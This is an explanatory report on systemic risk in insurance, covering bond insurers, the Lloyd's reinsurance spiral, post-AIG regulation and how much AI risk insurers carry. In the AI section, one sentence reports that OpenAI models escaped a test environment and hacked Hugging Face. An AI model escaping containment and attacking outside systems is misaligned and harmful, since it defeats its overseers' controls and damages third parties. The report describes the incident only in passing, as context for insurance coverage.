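Unlike AIGFP, the bond insurers were regulated insurers. As Harrington explains, the rules barred them from selling other kinds of insurance and generally made them keep half of each year's premiums in a special reserve for ten years. They also mostly refused to post collateral.

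But they had very little capital relative to the debt they guaranteed. The Geneva Association reports that in 2006 each company's equity was 1.2% of that debt. That may have been enough for city bonds, but it was far too little for mortgages. By the end of 2008 the figure was 0.1% at MBIA and −0.9% at Ambac, so Ambac's debts exceeded its assets.

The harm spread through credit ratings. Suppose a city with an A rating pays Ambac to guarantee its bond, which gives the bond Ambac's AAA rating. If Ambac is then downgraded to A, the bond loses its AAA rating, even though the city has made every payment. Investors across the country have to record a loss, and those allowed to hold only AAA bonds have to sell. Ambac had guaranteed hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, so one downgrade could affect a huge number of securities.

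The Geneva Association notes that refusing to post collateral also made the bond insurers' customers more nervous, because they would be unprotected if the insurer collapsed. Without collateral, the seller has more time than AIG had, but the buyer bears more of the risk that the seller will fail.

Harrington wrote in 2009 that no bond insurer had yet become impaired, and he gave the rules some of the credit. But in March 2010 Wisconsin's insurance regulator took control of Ambac's most troubled policies and suspended payments on them, and Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy that November. Harrington was still right that the bond insurers' losses did not endanger anyone's home or car insurance, because those companies could sell only bond insurance.

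Regulated insurers made the same bet on American housing with too little capital, which weakens the claim that AIG got into trouble only because AIGFP escaped insurance regulation. The rules and the lack of collateral calls mainly slowed these insurers' decline.

### The spiral at Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London is a market where groups of investors, known as syndicates, insure large risks such as ships and oil platforms. The bond insurers' defenders can argue that guaranteeing mortgage debt is really a form of banking, but that argument does not apply to Lloyd's.

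In the 1980s many Lloyd's syndicates sold each other excess-of-loss reinsurance, which pays the part of a loss above a set amount, up to a limit. Suppose syndicate A claims on its reinsurance from B, B claims on C, and C claims on A. A has already paid the share of the loss it agreed to keep, so it passes all of C's claim on to B. The claim goes round until one syndicate's reinsurance runs out, and that syndicate has to pay. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a 1994 court case that described this as "a multiple game of pass the parcel".

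Bain gives an example in *Insurance Spirals and the London Market*. Two hundred insurers each cover $6 million of a $1.2 billion oil rig. Each keeps the first $1 million of its losses and buys reinsurance for the rest. A hundred outside firms help to reinsure the lowest layers, but the 200 insurers reinsure each other for everything above that. Fifty of the insurers buy $5 million of reinsurance, which seems to cover the rest of their share of the rig. The other 150 buy $10 million.

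An accident then causes $550 million of damage. If the 200 insurers had shared this equally, each would have lost $2.75 million. Instead, the losses fall as follows.

| | Number of firms | Loss per firm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers with $5 million of reinsurance | 50 | $6 million | $300 million |
| Insurers with $10 million of reinsurance | 150 | $1 million | $150 million |
| Outside reinsurers | 100 | $1 million | $100 million |

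The spiral has concentrated the loss on the 50 insurers that ran out of reinsurance first. If the rig were a total loss, Bain's formulas imply that reinsurance would increase each of these insurers' losses by about 50%, from the $6 million of the rig it originally insured to $9.25 million.

Total claims also grow much faster than the damage. Damage of $300 million produces $600 million of claims, but another $1 million of damage pushes the total above $1.3 billion. At that point the outside firms have stopped paying, so the extra claims circulate among the 200 insurers until the first 50 run out of cover.

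Something similar happened after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988. Claims reached about ten times the insured loss, according to an official inquiry cited by Bain. The spiral also drew losses from elsewhere into London. A mid-1980s estimate put Lloyd's share of a major American storm at about 15%, but Lloyd's bore around 36% of the losses from Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Some Lloyd's syndicates lost an estimated £3.5 billion on this kind of business between 1989 and 1992.

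Underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, had priced the highest layers of reinsurance cheaply because only an enormous loss would normally reach them. But in the spiral, a moderate loss could climb through the layers almost undiminished. Some Lloyd's underwriters noticed the error and made a nearly riskless profit by selling reinsurance on low layers and buying it more cheaply on high ones. AIGFP made a similar pricing mistake when it assumed that the lower slices of a CDO would protect the top slice.

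The others could not easily have calculated their risk, because that required knowing the details of the contracts between the other firms, which Bain thinks was impracticable. An underwriter could see how much reinsurance a syndicate had bought, but not how much of it would lead back to the same group of firms.

*The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) identifies the collapse of these arrangements as a key factor in the crisis at Lloyd's in the early 1990s. According to Mayer Brown, another law firm, more than 4,000 of the claims were still in dispute at the time of a 2009 trial, twenty years after the Exxon Valdez oil spill that had caused some of them.

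The spiral is the best evidence against Harrington's view that catastrophes do not cause contagion among insurers. It involved no mortgages, derivatives or depositors. But it also supports part of his case, because its losses emerged over years and did not set off a wider financial crisis.

### When solvent insurers withdraw

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15 billion. Around ten small insurers failed, but the larger ones could pay. Many of the survivors then decided they had too many customers near the coast and tried to drop some.

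Florida restricted how quickly they could do so. It also set up an insurer of last resort for homeowners who could not find cover, and a state fund to reinsure hurricane losses. By 1996 the insurer of last resort had more than 900,000 policies. The decisions of insurers that remained solvent had done more lasting damage to the market than the failures had.

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers bore most of this, and nearly all of them could pay, though the Japanese company Taisei Fire and Marine could not. But insurers had barely charged for terrorism cover until then and had no good way to estimate how often such attacks would happen or how large they might be.

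Many reinsurance contracts came up for renewal on 1 January 2002, and most reinsurers then excluded terrorism. The insurers that had relied on them did not want to carry the whole risk, so they asked state regulators to let them exclude it too. Within a few months, 45 states had agreed for most commercial policies. Employees' injuries were an important exception, because state law generally required insurers to cover them whatever the cause.

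A shortage of capital does not fully explain the withdrawal. Investors quickly put billions of dollars into new reinsurers in Bermuda, but cover for terrorism remained scarce and expensive. Some developers and lenders delayed projects because they could not insure prominent buildings, though the evidence of wider economic damage is limited. Congress created a government backstop in November 2002.

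Other research suggests this pattern is common. Acharya and Richardson cite studies showing that the price of catastrophe insurance rises sharply after a disaster, even for risks the disaster did not affect. Another study found that lenders reduced credit for earthquake-prone property in California after the earthquakes of the 1990s.

Harrington accepts that catastrophes can disrupt insurance markets and do some economic harm, but he does not count this as systemic risk, because the insurers are all reacting to the same event rather than bringing each other down. That is a reasonable use of the term, but a developer still cannot get a loan if nobody will insure the building.

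### When insurers share a risk model

Insurers can make the same mistake even if they have no contracts with each other, because most of them estimate catastrophe losses with computer models from a few specialist firms. A survey in Bermuda, a centre of the reinsurance business, found that 59% of responding insurers and reinsurers used only one such model in 2017, up from 39% in 2011. The share using three fell from 21% to zero.

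Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, studied the effects this might have. They cite a much older example of a shared misjudgement. In 1693 a French attack on a convoy of about 400 merchant ships bankrupted 33 English underwriters, who had underestimated the danger of so many ships sailing together. Parliament considered a bailout but rejected it.

The simulation has 20,000 insured properties in four regions, and a catastrophe strikes each region about once every 33 years. Insurers and reinsurers use a risk model to decide how much cover they can afford to sell, and they go bankrupt if they cannot pay their claims. Each model underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three. If every firm uses the same model, a catastrophe in the region it underestimates hurts them all. If the firms are divided among four models, only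 a quarter of them underestimate the risk in any one region.

Heinrich and his colleagues compared industries with one, two, three and four models. They simulated each industry 400 times over 333 years, using the same catastrophes for all four, and discarded the first century of each run. They counted the events in which more than 10% of firms failed. They repeated the simulations without reinsurance, and again with half the safety margin, so firms held half as much capital for the same estimated risk.

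| Number of risk models | Standard case | No reinsurance | Half the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

In the standard case, going from one model to four cut the number of large failures by 63%. About 50% more properties were uninsured with one model than with four.

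Capital made an even bigger difference. An industry with one model and the full safety margin had fewer than half as many large failures as an industry with four models and half the margin. With two or more models, reinsurance increased the number of large failures by roughly 20%, because a reinsurer's failure could cause its customers to fail, but it also allowed firms to insure more properties.

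Heinrich and colleagues say their results come from an "entirely hypothetical world". They did not fit the simulation to data from real insurers, and they acknowledge that its simplified capital rule makes bankruptcies too frequent. The comparison between the columns is therefore more useful than the numbers themselves. The insurer MS Amlin paid for the research.

The benefit of using several models is probably also smaller in reality than in the simulation, which assumes that each model's worst error is in a different region. Real models often rely on the same historical records and scientific theories, so they may all underestimate the same risk. Four models would then offer little more protection than one. Similarly, bankers, rating agencies and AIGFP used different methods but all misjudged American house prices.

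### Three kinds of harm

Most of the debate about insurance and systemic risk concerns insurers that fail. The harm from a failure depends on whom the insurer owes, how much, and how soon its creditors can demand payment. Harrington and the Geneva Association are largely right that an ordinary insurer's failure is less dangerous than a bank's because claims come due slowly. The Lloyd's spiral shows that insurers can still cause each other to fail, but usually slowly enough for regulators and courts to deal with the losses.

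Slow claims help much less when an insurer withdraws cover. Most commercial policies last a year, so protection can disappear at the next renewal even if every insurer is solvent. Withdrawing cover may be prudent for the insurer, as it was when insurers excluded terrorism after 11 September. That protected each company's capital but left many businesses without cover at the same time.

An insurer can also do harm because people trust it for protection it cannot deliver. Customers who feel protected take more risk, so the harm begins before any loss occurs. Investors bought bonds because of Ambac's AAA rating, and Lloyd's underwriters accepted more business because they thought they had passed the risk on. Banks held mortgage CDOs that they might have avoided without AIGFP's swaps.

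*Impact of credit default swaps on financial contagion* (Maeno, Morinaga and colleagues, 2014) simulated this effect among 500 banks that bought default protection from the ten largest. The protection alone hardly changed the number of banks that failed in a crisis. But when the protected banks responded by making more loans, failures rose sharply. The simulation covers only banks and leaves out collateral calls, so it cannot show how large the effect was in 2008.

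## What rules followed, and would they have stopped AIG?

AIG had more than 400 regulators in 2008, by Peirce's count, but none noticed in time that AIGFP and the life insurers had made the same bet. Congress, state regulators and international supervisors have since written new rules for swaps, securities lending and large insurance groups. Some of these rules would have made AIG's collapse much less likely, but under others, regulators would probably still have missed the problem. One of the most ambitious reforms, federal supervision of systemically important insurers, no longer applies to any insurer.

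### The gaps in 2008

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 exempted most swaps between large institutions from federal regulation and overrode state gambling laws that might have covered them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that this deregulation also barred state insurance regulators from overseeing AIG's swaps (conclusions reprinted by Insurance Journal).

The law may have been less clear than that. In 2000 New York's insurance department said that a swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had lost anything. A few days after AIG's rescue, the department announced that it would regulate swaps as insurance when the buyer owned the debt they covered, but it shelved the plan in November.

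The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, supervised AIG as a group because AIG had opened a savings bank. That bank held only 0.14% of the group's assets at the end of 2008. The Congressional Oversight Panel thought the OTS had no authority over the swap business, but the Commission found that the OTS was responsible for the whole company, including AIGFP, and had not understood this. In practice, the OTS relied on other regulators to watch the companies they supervised, which held about 85% of AIG's capital.

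The OTS briefly reviewed AIGFP's swaps in 2007 and recommended that AIG revisit its model's assumptions because the subprime market was worsening. It planned a thorough review for 2008. In March 2008 it lowered its own rating of AIG, and in August it approved AIG's plan for fixing the problems, about a month before the company ran out of cash. Peirce found little sign that the agency had considered securities lending as a threat to AIG's cash.

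State regulators could have examined the lending programme, but their rules did not explicitly require detailed disclosure and AIG did not volunteer the details. The programme also pooled bonds from insurers in several states, which Dinallo later said led to "regulatory assignment questions". Texas, the lead state for AIG's life insurers, seems to have been the first to raise concerns with the company. It did so in October 2007, the month the programme peaked.

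### Would insurance regulation have been enough?

The Commission concluded that regulating the swaps as insurance would have prevented AIG "from acting in such a risky manner". AIG would have had to hold adequate capital reserves, and it could not have sold protection to speculators or agreed to post collateral.

The reserve required of bond insurers would have covered only a small part of AIG's loss, which weakens the argument about reserves. Suppose AIGFP earned $20,000 a year for every $10 million it covered, as in the earlier example. Its $78 billion of multi-sector swaps would have brought in $156 million a year. Bond insurers generally had to put half of each year's premiums into a special reserve, so AIGFP would have set aside about $230 million after three years. AIG's recorded loss on these swaps had reached $11.3 billion by the end of 2007.

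Capital requirements might not have helped much more. Ambac and MBIA were regulated insurers, and in 2006 each had equity of just 1.2% of the debt it guaranteed. At that ratio, AIGFP would have had about $0.9 billion behind its multi-sector swaps. Later write-downs on the kind of CDO it had mostly insured came to 12% of face value, ten times that ratio. The Commission's claim depends on regulators knowing how much capital was adequate, and those who oversaw the bond insurers did not.

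A ban on selling protection to speculators would probably have stopped only a minority of the trades. The banks sold Maiden Lane III about $62 billion of the insured CDOs, roughly four-fifths of the amount AIGFP had covered. Some banks may have obtained CDOs from their customers for this sale, so it doesn't prove that the banks owned them all along. But most of the protection evidently covered debts that somebody held.

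The collateral ban is the strongest part of the Commission's case. AIG had handed over $22.4 billion on the multi-sector swaps by 16 September 2008, and under the ban it could have kept that cash for other needs. It would probably have sold less protection too, since its willingness to post collateral helped attract buyers. But the banks would have been worse off if AIG had failed anyway. They would have had none of the $33.9 billion in collateral they were demanding, instead of being $11.4 billion short.

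The Commission could also have pointed to the rule that bond insurers may not sell other kinds of insurance. A separate bond insurer with its own capital could have failed without ruining the rest of AIG, if AIG had not guaranteed its debts. AIG's guarantee of AIGFP removed that separation.

None of these rules would have helped with securities lending. AIG's life insurers already had to meet insurance regulators' requirements for reserves, capital and investments, and they still lost about $21 billion on the programme. Insurance regulation of the swaps might well have kept AIG from running out of cash in September 2008, but some of its life insurers could still have failed.

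The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, provides that swaps are not insurance and that states may not regulate them as insurance. Federal regulators oversee them instead.

### Another regulator, or better risk management?

Peirce argues that AIG "did not need another regulator" but better risk management, and that it would have learned this from the market if the government had let it fail. Her best evidence is that the securities lending losses arose in heavily regulated companies.

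Some people at AIG also understood the danger. In November 2007 its auditor told senior managers that some units had cut their subprime exposure in late 2005 while others increased theirs. The auditor thought this showed a failure to assess the risk across the group. A regulator would have had to overrule managers who had already heard similar warnings from their own staff.

However, a company can have 400 regulators and still lack one that can see the whole company. Both of AIG's bets drew on the parent's cash, and the only American agency in a position to assess the two together was the OTS, which was set up to supervise savings banks. Its failure is a good argument against choosing it as the supervisor, but a weaker argument against group supervision.

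Market discipline also depends on investors knowing a company's risks. AIG's 2006 annual report did not show how much mortgage debt AIGFP had insured, so investors had little chance to object. Even a well-informed company has reason to take too much risk if others, such as companies that borrow from money market funds, would bear part of the damage from its failure.

Peirce's argument about the rescue is stronger. The Congressional Oversight Panel also expected the rescue to make lenders less careful. Her point about risk management is compatible with regulation. The Commission itself blamed AIG's "profound failure in corporate governance", and a regulator can require a company to calculate how much cash it would need in a crisis, which AIG had been slow to do.

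### Clearing and daily margin

Dodd-Frank was meant to prevent a seller of swaps from building up a huge position without setting money aside. It requires many standard swaps to go through a clearing house, a company that stands between the buyer and seller and has a separate contract with each. If one side fails, the other still has its contract with the clearing house.

According to the 2025 annual report of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators created by Dodd-Frank and chaired by the Treasury secretary, a clearing house takes two kinds of collateral. Initial margin is a deposit against the losses the clearing house might suffer if a member defaulted. Variation margin covers changes in a contract's value, which the clearing house calculates at least once a day.

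AIGFP's multi-sector swaps could not have gone through a clearing house because the CDOs rarely traded and had no reliable daily price. The rules for uncleared swaps, which regulators phased in between 2016 and 2022, are more relevant. They require dealers and large financial firms to exchange variation margin daily and, above a certain size, to also post initial margin.

In the earlier example of a $1 billion CDO slice, a downgrade of AIG made $40 million due at once. With daily margin and no threshold, AIGFP would already have paid that money as the price fell, so the downgrade would not have added to what it owed.

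Daily margin would therefore have revealed AIG's problem sooner. With no threshold, and if AIG and the banks had agreed on prices, AIG would have paid out roughly $11 billion by the end of 2007, about 12% of its equity. AIG could still raise money from investors then, as it did in May 2008, and its senior executives would almost certainly have learned that the swaps required collateral.

Initial margin might have limited the business from the start. The standard American schedule sets it at 10% of the amount covered for credit contracts longer than five years, although firms can use approved models that give a lower figure. At 10%, AIGFP would have had to tie up $7.8 billion to earn the $156 million a year assumed above, so it would probably have charged much more or sold much less.

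The weakness of margin rules is that they require a price. For securities like AIGFP's CDOs, daily margin calls could have meant repeating the price dispute with Goldman every day.

Margin can also leave a company short of cash when it has lost nothing overall. Suppose a life insurer has promised customers fixed payments many years from now. These promises cost more to fund if interest rates fall, so the insurer buys an interest rate swap that gains value when rates fall. Rates then rise, and the swap loses $500 million while the present cost of the promises falls by $500 million. The insurer is no poorer, but it owes $500 million in cash immediately, and the savings on its promises will arrive over decades.

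When interest rates rise, life insurers can face margin calls just as customers withdraw their money for more attractive investments. Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *The transformation of the life insurance industry*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The study also discusses the British government bond crisis of 2022, when pension funds struggled to meet margin calls and had to sell assets into a falling market.

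Initial margin can rise even if a company's position stays the same. FSOC reports that the initial margin on each S&P 500 futures contract rose by more than 37% between 2 April and 12 May 2025. A firm that had posted $100 million on these futures would have needed more than $37 million extra, on top of any losses it had to cover. Clearing houses had no major incidents during that period, but such calls take cash from firms when markets are already under strain.

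Margin rules reduce the chance that a company builds up enormous hidden losses, but they require companies to keep more cash or easily sold assets ready. They would have dealt with much of the danger in AIGFP's swaps, though not with the banks that wanted their cash back from the lending programme.

### Designating companies as systemically important

Dodd-Frank also let FSOC place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Congress meant this to close the gap left by the OTS, which it abolished. FSOC has designated four companies.

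| Company | Designated | Released |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016, by court ruling |

By then AIG was much smaller, with just over half its 2007 assets in early 2013. The Federal Reserve proposed capital rules for designated insurers in 2016 but never completed them, so designation brought more supervision but not the capital standard that was supposed to come with it.

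MetLife sued and won. A federal district judge ruled that the council had not properly assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble and had ignored the cost of designation. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. In 2019 the council issued new guidance that required it to assess both, but it removed those requirements in 2023, as the law firm Venable explains in *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023).

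In March 2026 the council proposed bringing them back. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), the council would also have to address risky activities across the financial system first, and consider designating a company only if that was not enough. It would define a threat to financial stability as one that could inflict "severe damage" on the broader economy, a higher bar than in 2023. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the cost-benefit test is consistent with the MetLife ruling.

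The likelihood test can decide whether a company is designated. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $1 billion a year. Designation is worth $2.5 billion a year if the chance of failure is 1% a year, but only $250 million, less than it costs, if the chance is 0.1%. In 2006 AIG had an AA rating and models that showed almost no risk in its swaps, so a regulator would probably have chosen the lower figure.

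If the council leaves out likelihood and assumes that a large insurer has failed, it can find that almost any of them could cause harm, however well run. MetLife's objection was reasonable, but a test of likelihood would work badly for companies like AIG, whose danger lay in a risk that almost everybody had underestimated.

Regulating activities first has the advantage that a rule on swaps applies to every dealer, so business cannot simply move to a company that the council has overlooked. Jonathan Gould, the federal regulator of national banks, who had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, supports the proposal because it would address risks "at their source", according to American Banker. But AIG combined two activities that relied on the same cash. One regulator could have judged the swaps manageable and another could have judged the securities lending manageable, without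 either calculating what would happen if both activities needed cash in the same week.

In practice, designation has been dormant for years. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a council of inspectors general (CIGFO), found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024. The committee's charter required quarterly meetings, but FSOC explained that it had no company under consideration. Other committees continued to monitor risks, and the auditors found no failure to carry out the law.

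The council's priorities have also shifted. Its 2025 annual report treated economic growth and security as the foundations of financial stability, according to the law firm Orrick. In July 2026 the council was still working on the final designation guidance (FSOC, 2026). The only votes reported for 29 September were on its budget and the minutes of an earlier meeting (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

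### State and international capital rules

The states responded most directly to AIG's securities lending. In 2010 they began requiring insurers, through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state rules, to list the investments they had bought with cash from securities lending and show when these would mature. Such a report would have made it hard to miss that AIG was funding long-term mortgage securities with one-month loans.

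In 2020 the NAIC added two tools for supervising groups. The group capital calculation adds up the capital of all the companies in a group, including those that are not insurers, and compares it with the amount they need. It informs regulators but does not set a minimum for the group. The other tool is a stress test of whether large life insurers could raise enough cash in a crisis.

Adding up a group's capital could have been falsely reassuring in AIG's case, because the total for its life insurers would have hidden the eight that would have had negative capital without a rescue. The stress test addresses AIG's problem better because it directly measures whether a company could run out of cash.

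The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) adopted its Insurance Capital Standard in December 2024, after more than a decade of work. The standard calls for large international insurance groups to hold enough capital to survive a loss expected no more than once in 200 years. The IAIS cannot impose it, so each country has to write it into its own rules. The United States plans to use a different method, based on adding up the capital requirements of a group's companies. The IAIS has accepted that method as comparable.

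A one-in-200 standard implies 99.5% confidence. AIGFP's standard for each swap was 99.85%, in a scenario already centred on a severe recession. The two are not directly comparable, because the international standard covers a whole group over one year. But AIGFP's experience shows that a high confidence level offers little protection if the model behind it underestimates how closely the risks are related.

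International supervisors have also stopped listing individual insurers as systemically important. They listed AIG in 2013 but later switched to monitoring risks across the industry. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, reaffirmed its use of this approach, according to IAIS (2025).

### Private credit and offshore reinsurance

Since these reforms began, many life insurers have invested more in private credit, which is loans to companies from investment funds and other lenders outside the public bond market. The private credit market reached about $2.1 trillion by 2023, according to IAIS's *2025 Global Insurance Market Report* (2025). These loans usually pay more than ordinary bonds, but they are harder to value and sell. Insurers' overall exposure is still moderate but growing quickly.

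Many life insurers also pass their obligations to reinsurers in places such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, where capital rules may be lighter. Some of these reinsurers belong to the same group as the insurer. Aquilina and colleagues found that major American life insurers had passed on more than $2 trillion of reserves by 2023, over four times the 2017 figure. The share going offshore rose from 15% to 40%. These figures imply that offshore reserves grew from roughly $75 billion to $800 billion.

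Private equity firms own or work with some of these insurers and may want them to buy loans that the firms have arranged. The insurer's managers then have a conflict of interest, and outsiders may struggle to value the loans. This arrangement resembles AIG's lending programme, in which one part of the group invested the life insurers' money and shared the profit.

Short-term funding has also grown. In 2024, American life insurers had over $200 billion outstanding in securities backed by funding agreements, which they use to borrow from institutional investors. They had also borrowed more than $150 billion from Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders. Some investors can withdraw at short notice by declining to renew. Research cited by Aquilina and colleagues found runs on one type of these securities as early as 2007, so AIG was not the only life insurer to face this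 danger.

Official assessments of the risk from insurers vary. Aquilina and colleagues find that life insurers have become more systemically important since the financial crisis, especially in the Americas and Asia. But in November 2025 the Treasury's Office of Financial Research described insurers' vulnerabilities as modest and little changed over the year, according to NOLHGA (2025), an association of state guaranty funds. The IAIS's indicators fell slightly and remained well below those for banks, according to the trade magazine ITIJ. These findings are compatible because a risk can grow over fifteen years, change little in the last year and still be smaller than the risk from banks.

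All these estimates are less reliable because regulators have limited information about the offshore companies. In its 2024 report, FSOC urged more disclosure of private investments and offshore reinsurance, according to LSTA, a trade association for the loan market. The NAIC is now requiring stress tests of captive reinsurers (those an insurer sets up within its own group) and offshore ones, National Mortgage News reports. Many of these reinsurers do not have to publish their finances, so investors and customers still cannot easily check whether they could pay in a crisis.

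## How much AI risk do insurers carry, and how correlated is it?

At the end of 2007, AIG knew that its swaps covered $527 billion of debt. Most insurers in late 2026 cannot give a similar figure for their exposure to AI. They cover many AI losses under policies that never mention AI, and they know little about which customers use it or for what. Most customers that use AI depend on a few AI companies, so one fault could lead to claims under many policies at once.

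### Silent coverage

Suppose an accounting firm has professional liability insurance on a form drafted in 2019. The policy pays if the firm's negligent mistakes cost its clients money. The firm now uses an AI tool to prepare tax returns, and the tool makes the same error in 400 of them. The policy doesn't mention AI, so the insurer probably has to pay. But the insurer set the premium for human accountants, who were unlikely to make the same mistake in 400 returns.

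Silent coverage is cover for AI losses under policies that neither name nor exclude AI. Insurers had a similar problem with "silent cyber". After the NotPetya malware spread worldwide in 2017, they realised that ordinary property policies might cover cyberattacks, and Lloyd's made its insurers state whether their policies did. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that silent AI is harder to pin down, because AI might be the cause of a loss, the tool somebody used to cause it, the product that failed or just part of the background.

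*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) is in silent coverage. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover and benefits if buyers doubt their older policies. The total exposure is unknown, so the percentage can't be converted into a dollar amount.

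Claims records don't help much in measuring how much AI risk insurers carry. Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, but AI is not among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Allianz says that insurers record many AI losses as cyber or product liability claims, and that most insurers are not set up to track AI's role. The low count could therefore mean few losses or poor records. The head of Allianz's AI claims centre calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", but the poor records make this hard to check.

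Insurers also struggle to see how their customers use AI. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a report by the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, explains that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. A company that uses it to summarise meetings looks the same as one that lets it approve payments. Insurers can send out questionnaires, but the answers soon go out of date.

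Trout and colleagues note that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported mature controls on autonomous agents. Underwriters may be choosing more careful customers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Even an insurer that knew all this might not know what it owed. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes CyberCube's grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of policy. CyberCube left all 66 squares blank because coverage depends on each insurer's wording. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Advisers then told corporate security chiefs to check how their cyber policies defined "user", because a policy that limited the term to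 employees or contractors might not cover damage by an AI agent.

RAND, a research organisation, studied insurers' regulatory filings and found that most had taken no position on AI losses. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, notes that RAND could directly identify the insurers that excluded AI, but identified those with no position by elimination. Insurers in the latter group may not have considered the question.

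### The spread of exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, wrote three AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure people or damage property. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), this exclusion applies to any system that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code.

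Some insurers wrote their own AI exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, describes an exclusion from W.R. Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover just because the person suing it claimed that AI was involved. Great American and AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI. AIG told them that claims would "likely increase over time", but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

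More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, by CSIS's count. In April the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

These figures count insurers that have permission to exclude AI, whether or not they do so. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers' use of the exclusions might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. The figures also miss many specialist insurers of unusual risks, which generally do not have to file their policy wording with the states.

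A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Most AI exposure could still be in silent coverage, because many of these policies would not have covered the same loss even if AI were not involved. Patent infringement, for example, generally requires a specialist policy. The table also gives every combination equal weight, regardless of how much money is at stake.

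An exclusion reduces the insurer's accumulation risk by leaving the loss with the customer, but it may fail. Trout and colleagues point out that without detailed technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether an AI model or the customer's own settings caused a loss. American courts usually read unclear wording in the customer's favour. The insurer could therefore still have to pay, without having charged for the risk.

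### Policies that name AI

Alongside the exclusions, a small market is growing in affirmative coverage, where insurers explicitly cover AI losses and charge for them. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers false outputs, poor performance and regulatory violations up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

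Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times as high as these. The policies can also be narrow. CSIS notes that AXA XL's AI extension covers companies that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. A company that uses such a service is probably more exposed to someone else's mistake, but its insurer has less chance to inspect the model.

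Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied on public descriptions, so they counted a product as covering false outputs if it was marketed that way. They treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound because the contracts may cover less.

Insurers of AI agents currently control accumulation risk by setting low limits and excluding events such as a widespread outage at an AI company. A customer may therefore have cover for its own agent's mistake but not for a fault that affects everyone using the same model. Without that exclusion, low limits protect insurers only partly, because they cap each customer's claim but not the number of customers who claim. A thousand claims at a $50 million limit would cost $50 billion.

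### What the AI companies can buy for themselves

The companies that build the most advanced models have trouble buying enough insurance. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors cost five times that amount, $1.5 billion, and the company's insurance did not pay for all of it (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

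In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Anthropic also warned that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list many possible disasters in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. They are better evidence of insurers' capacity, because Anthropic has tried to buy this insurance.

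OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive would help each company set money aside, but the company would still bear any loss the captive did not pass on to reinsurers.

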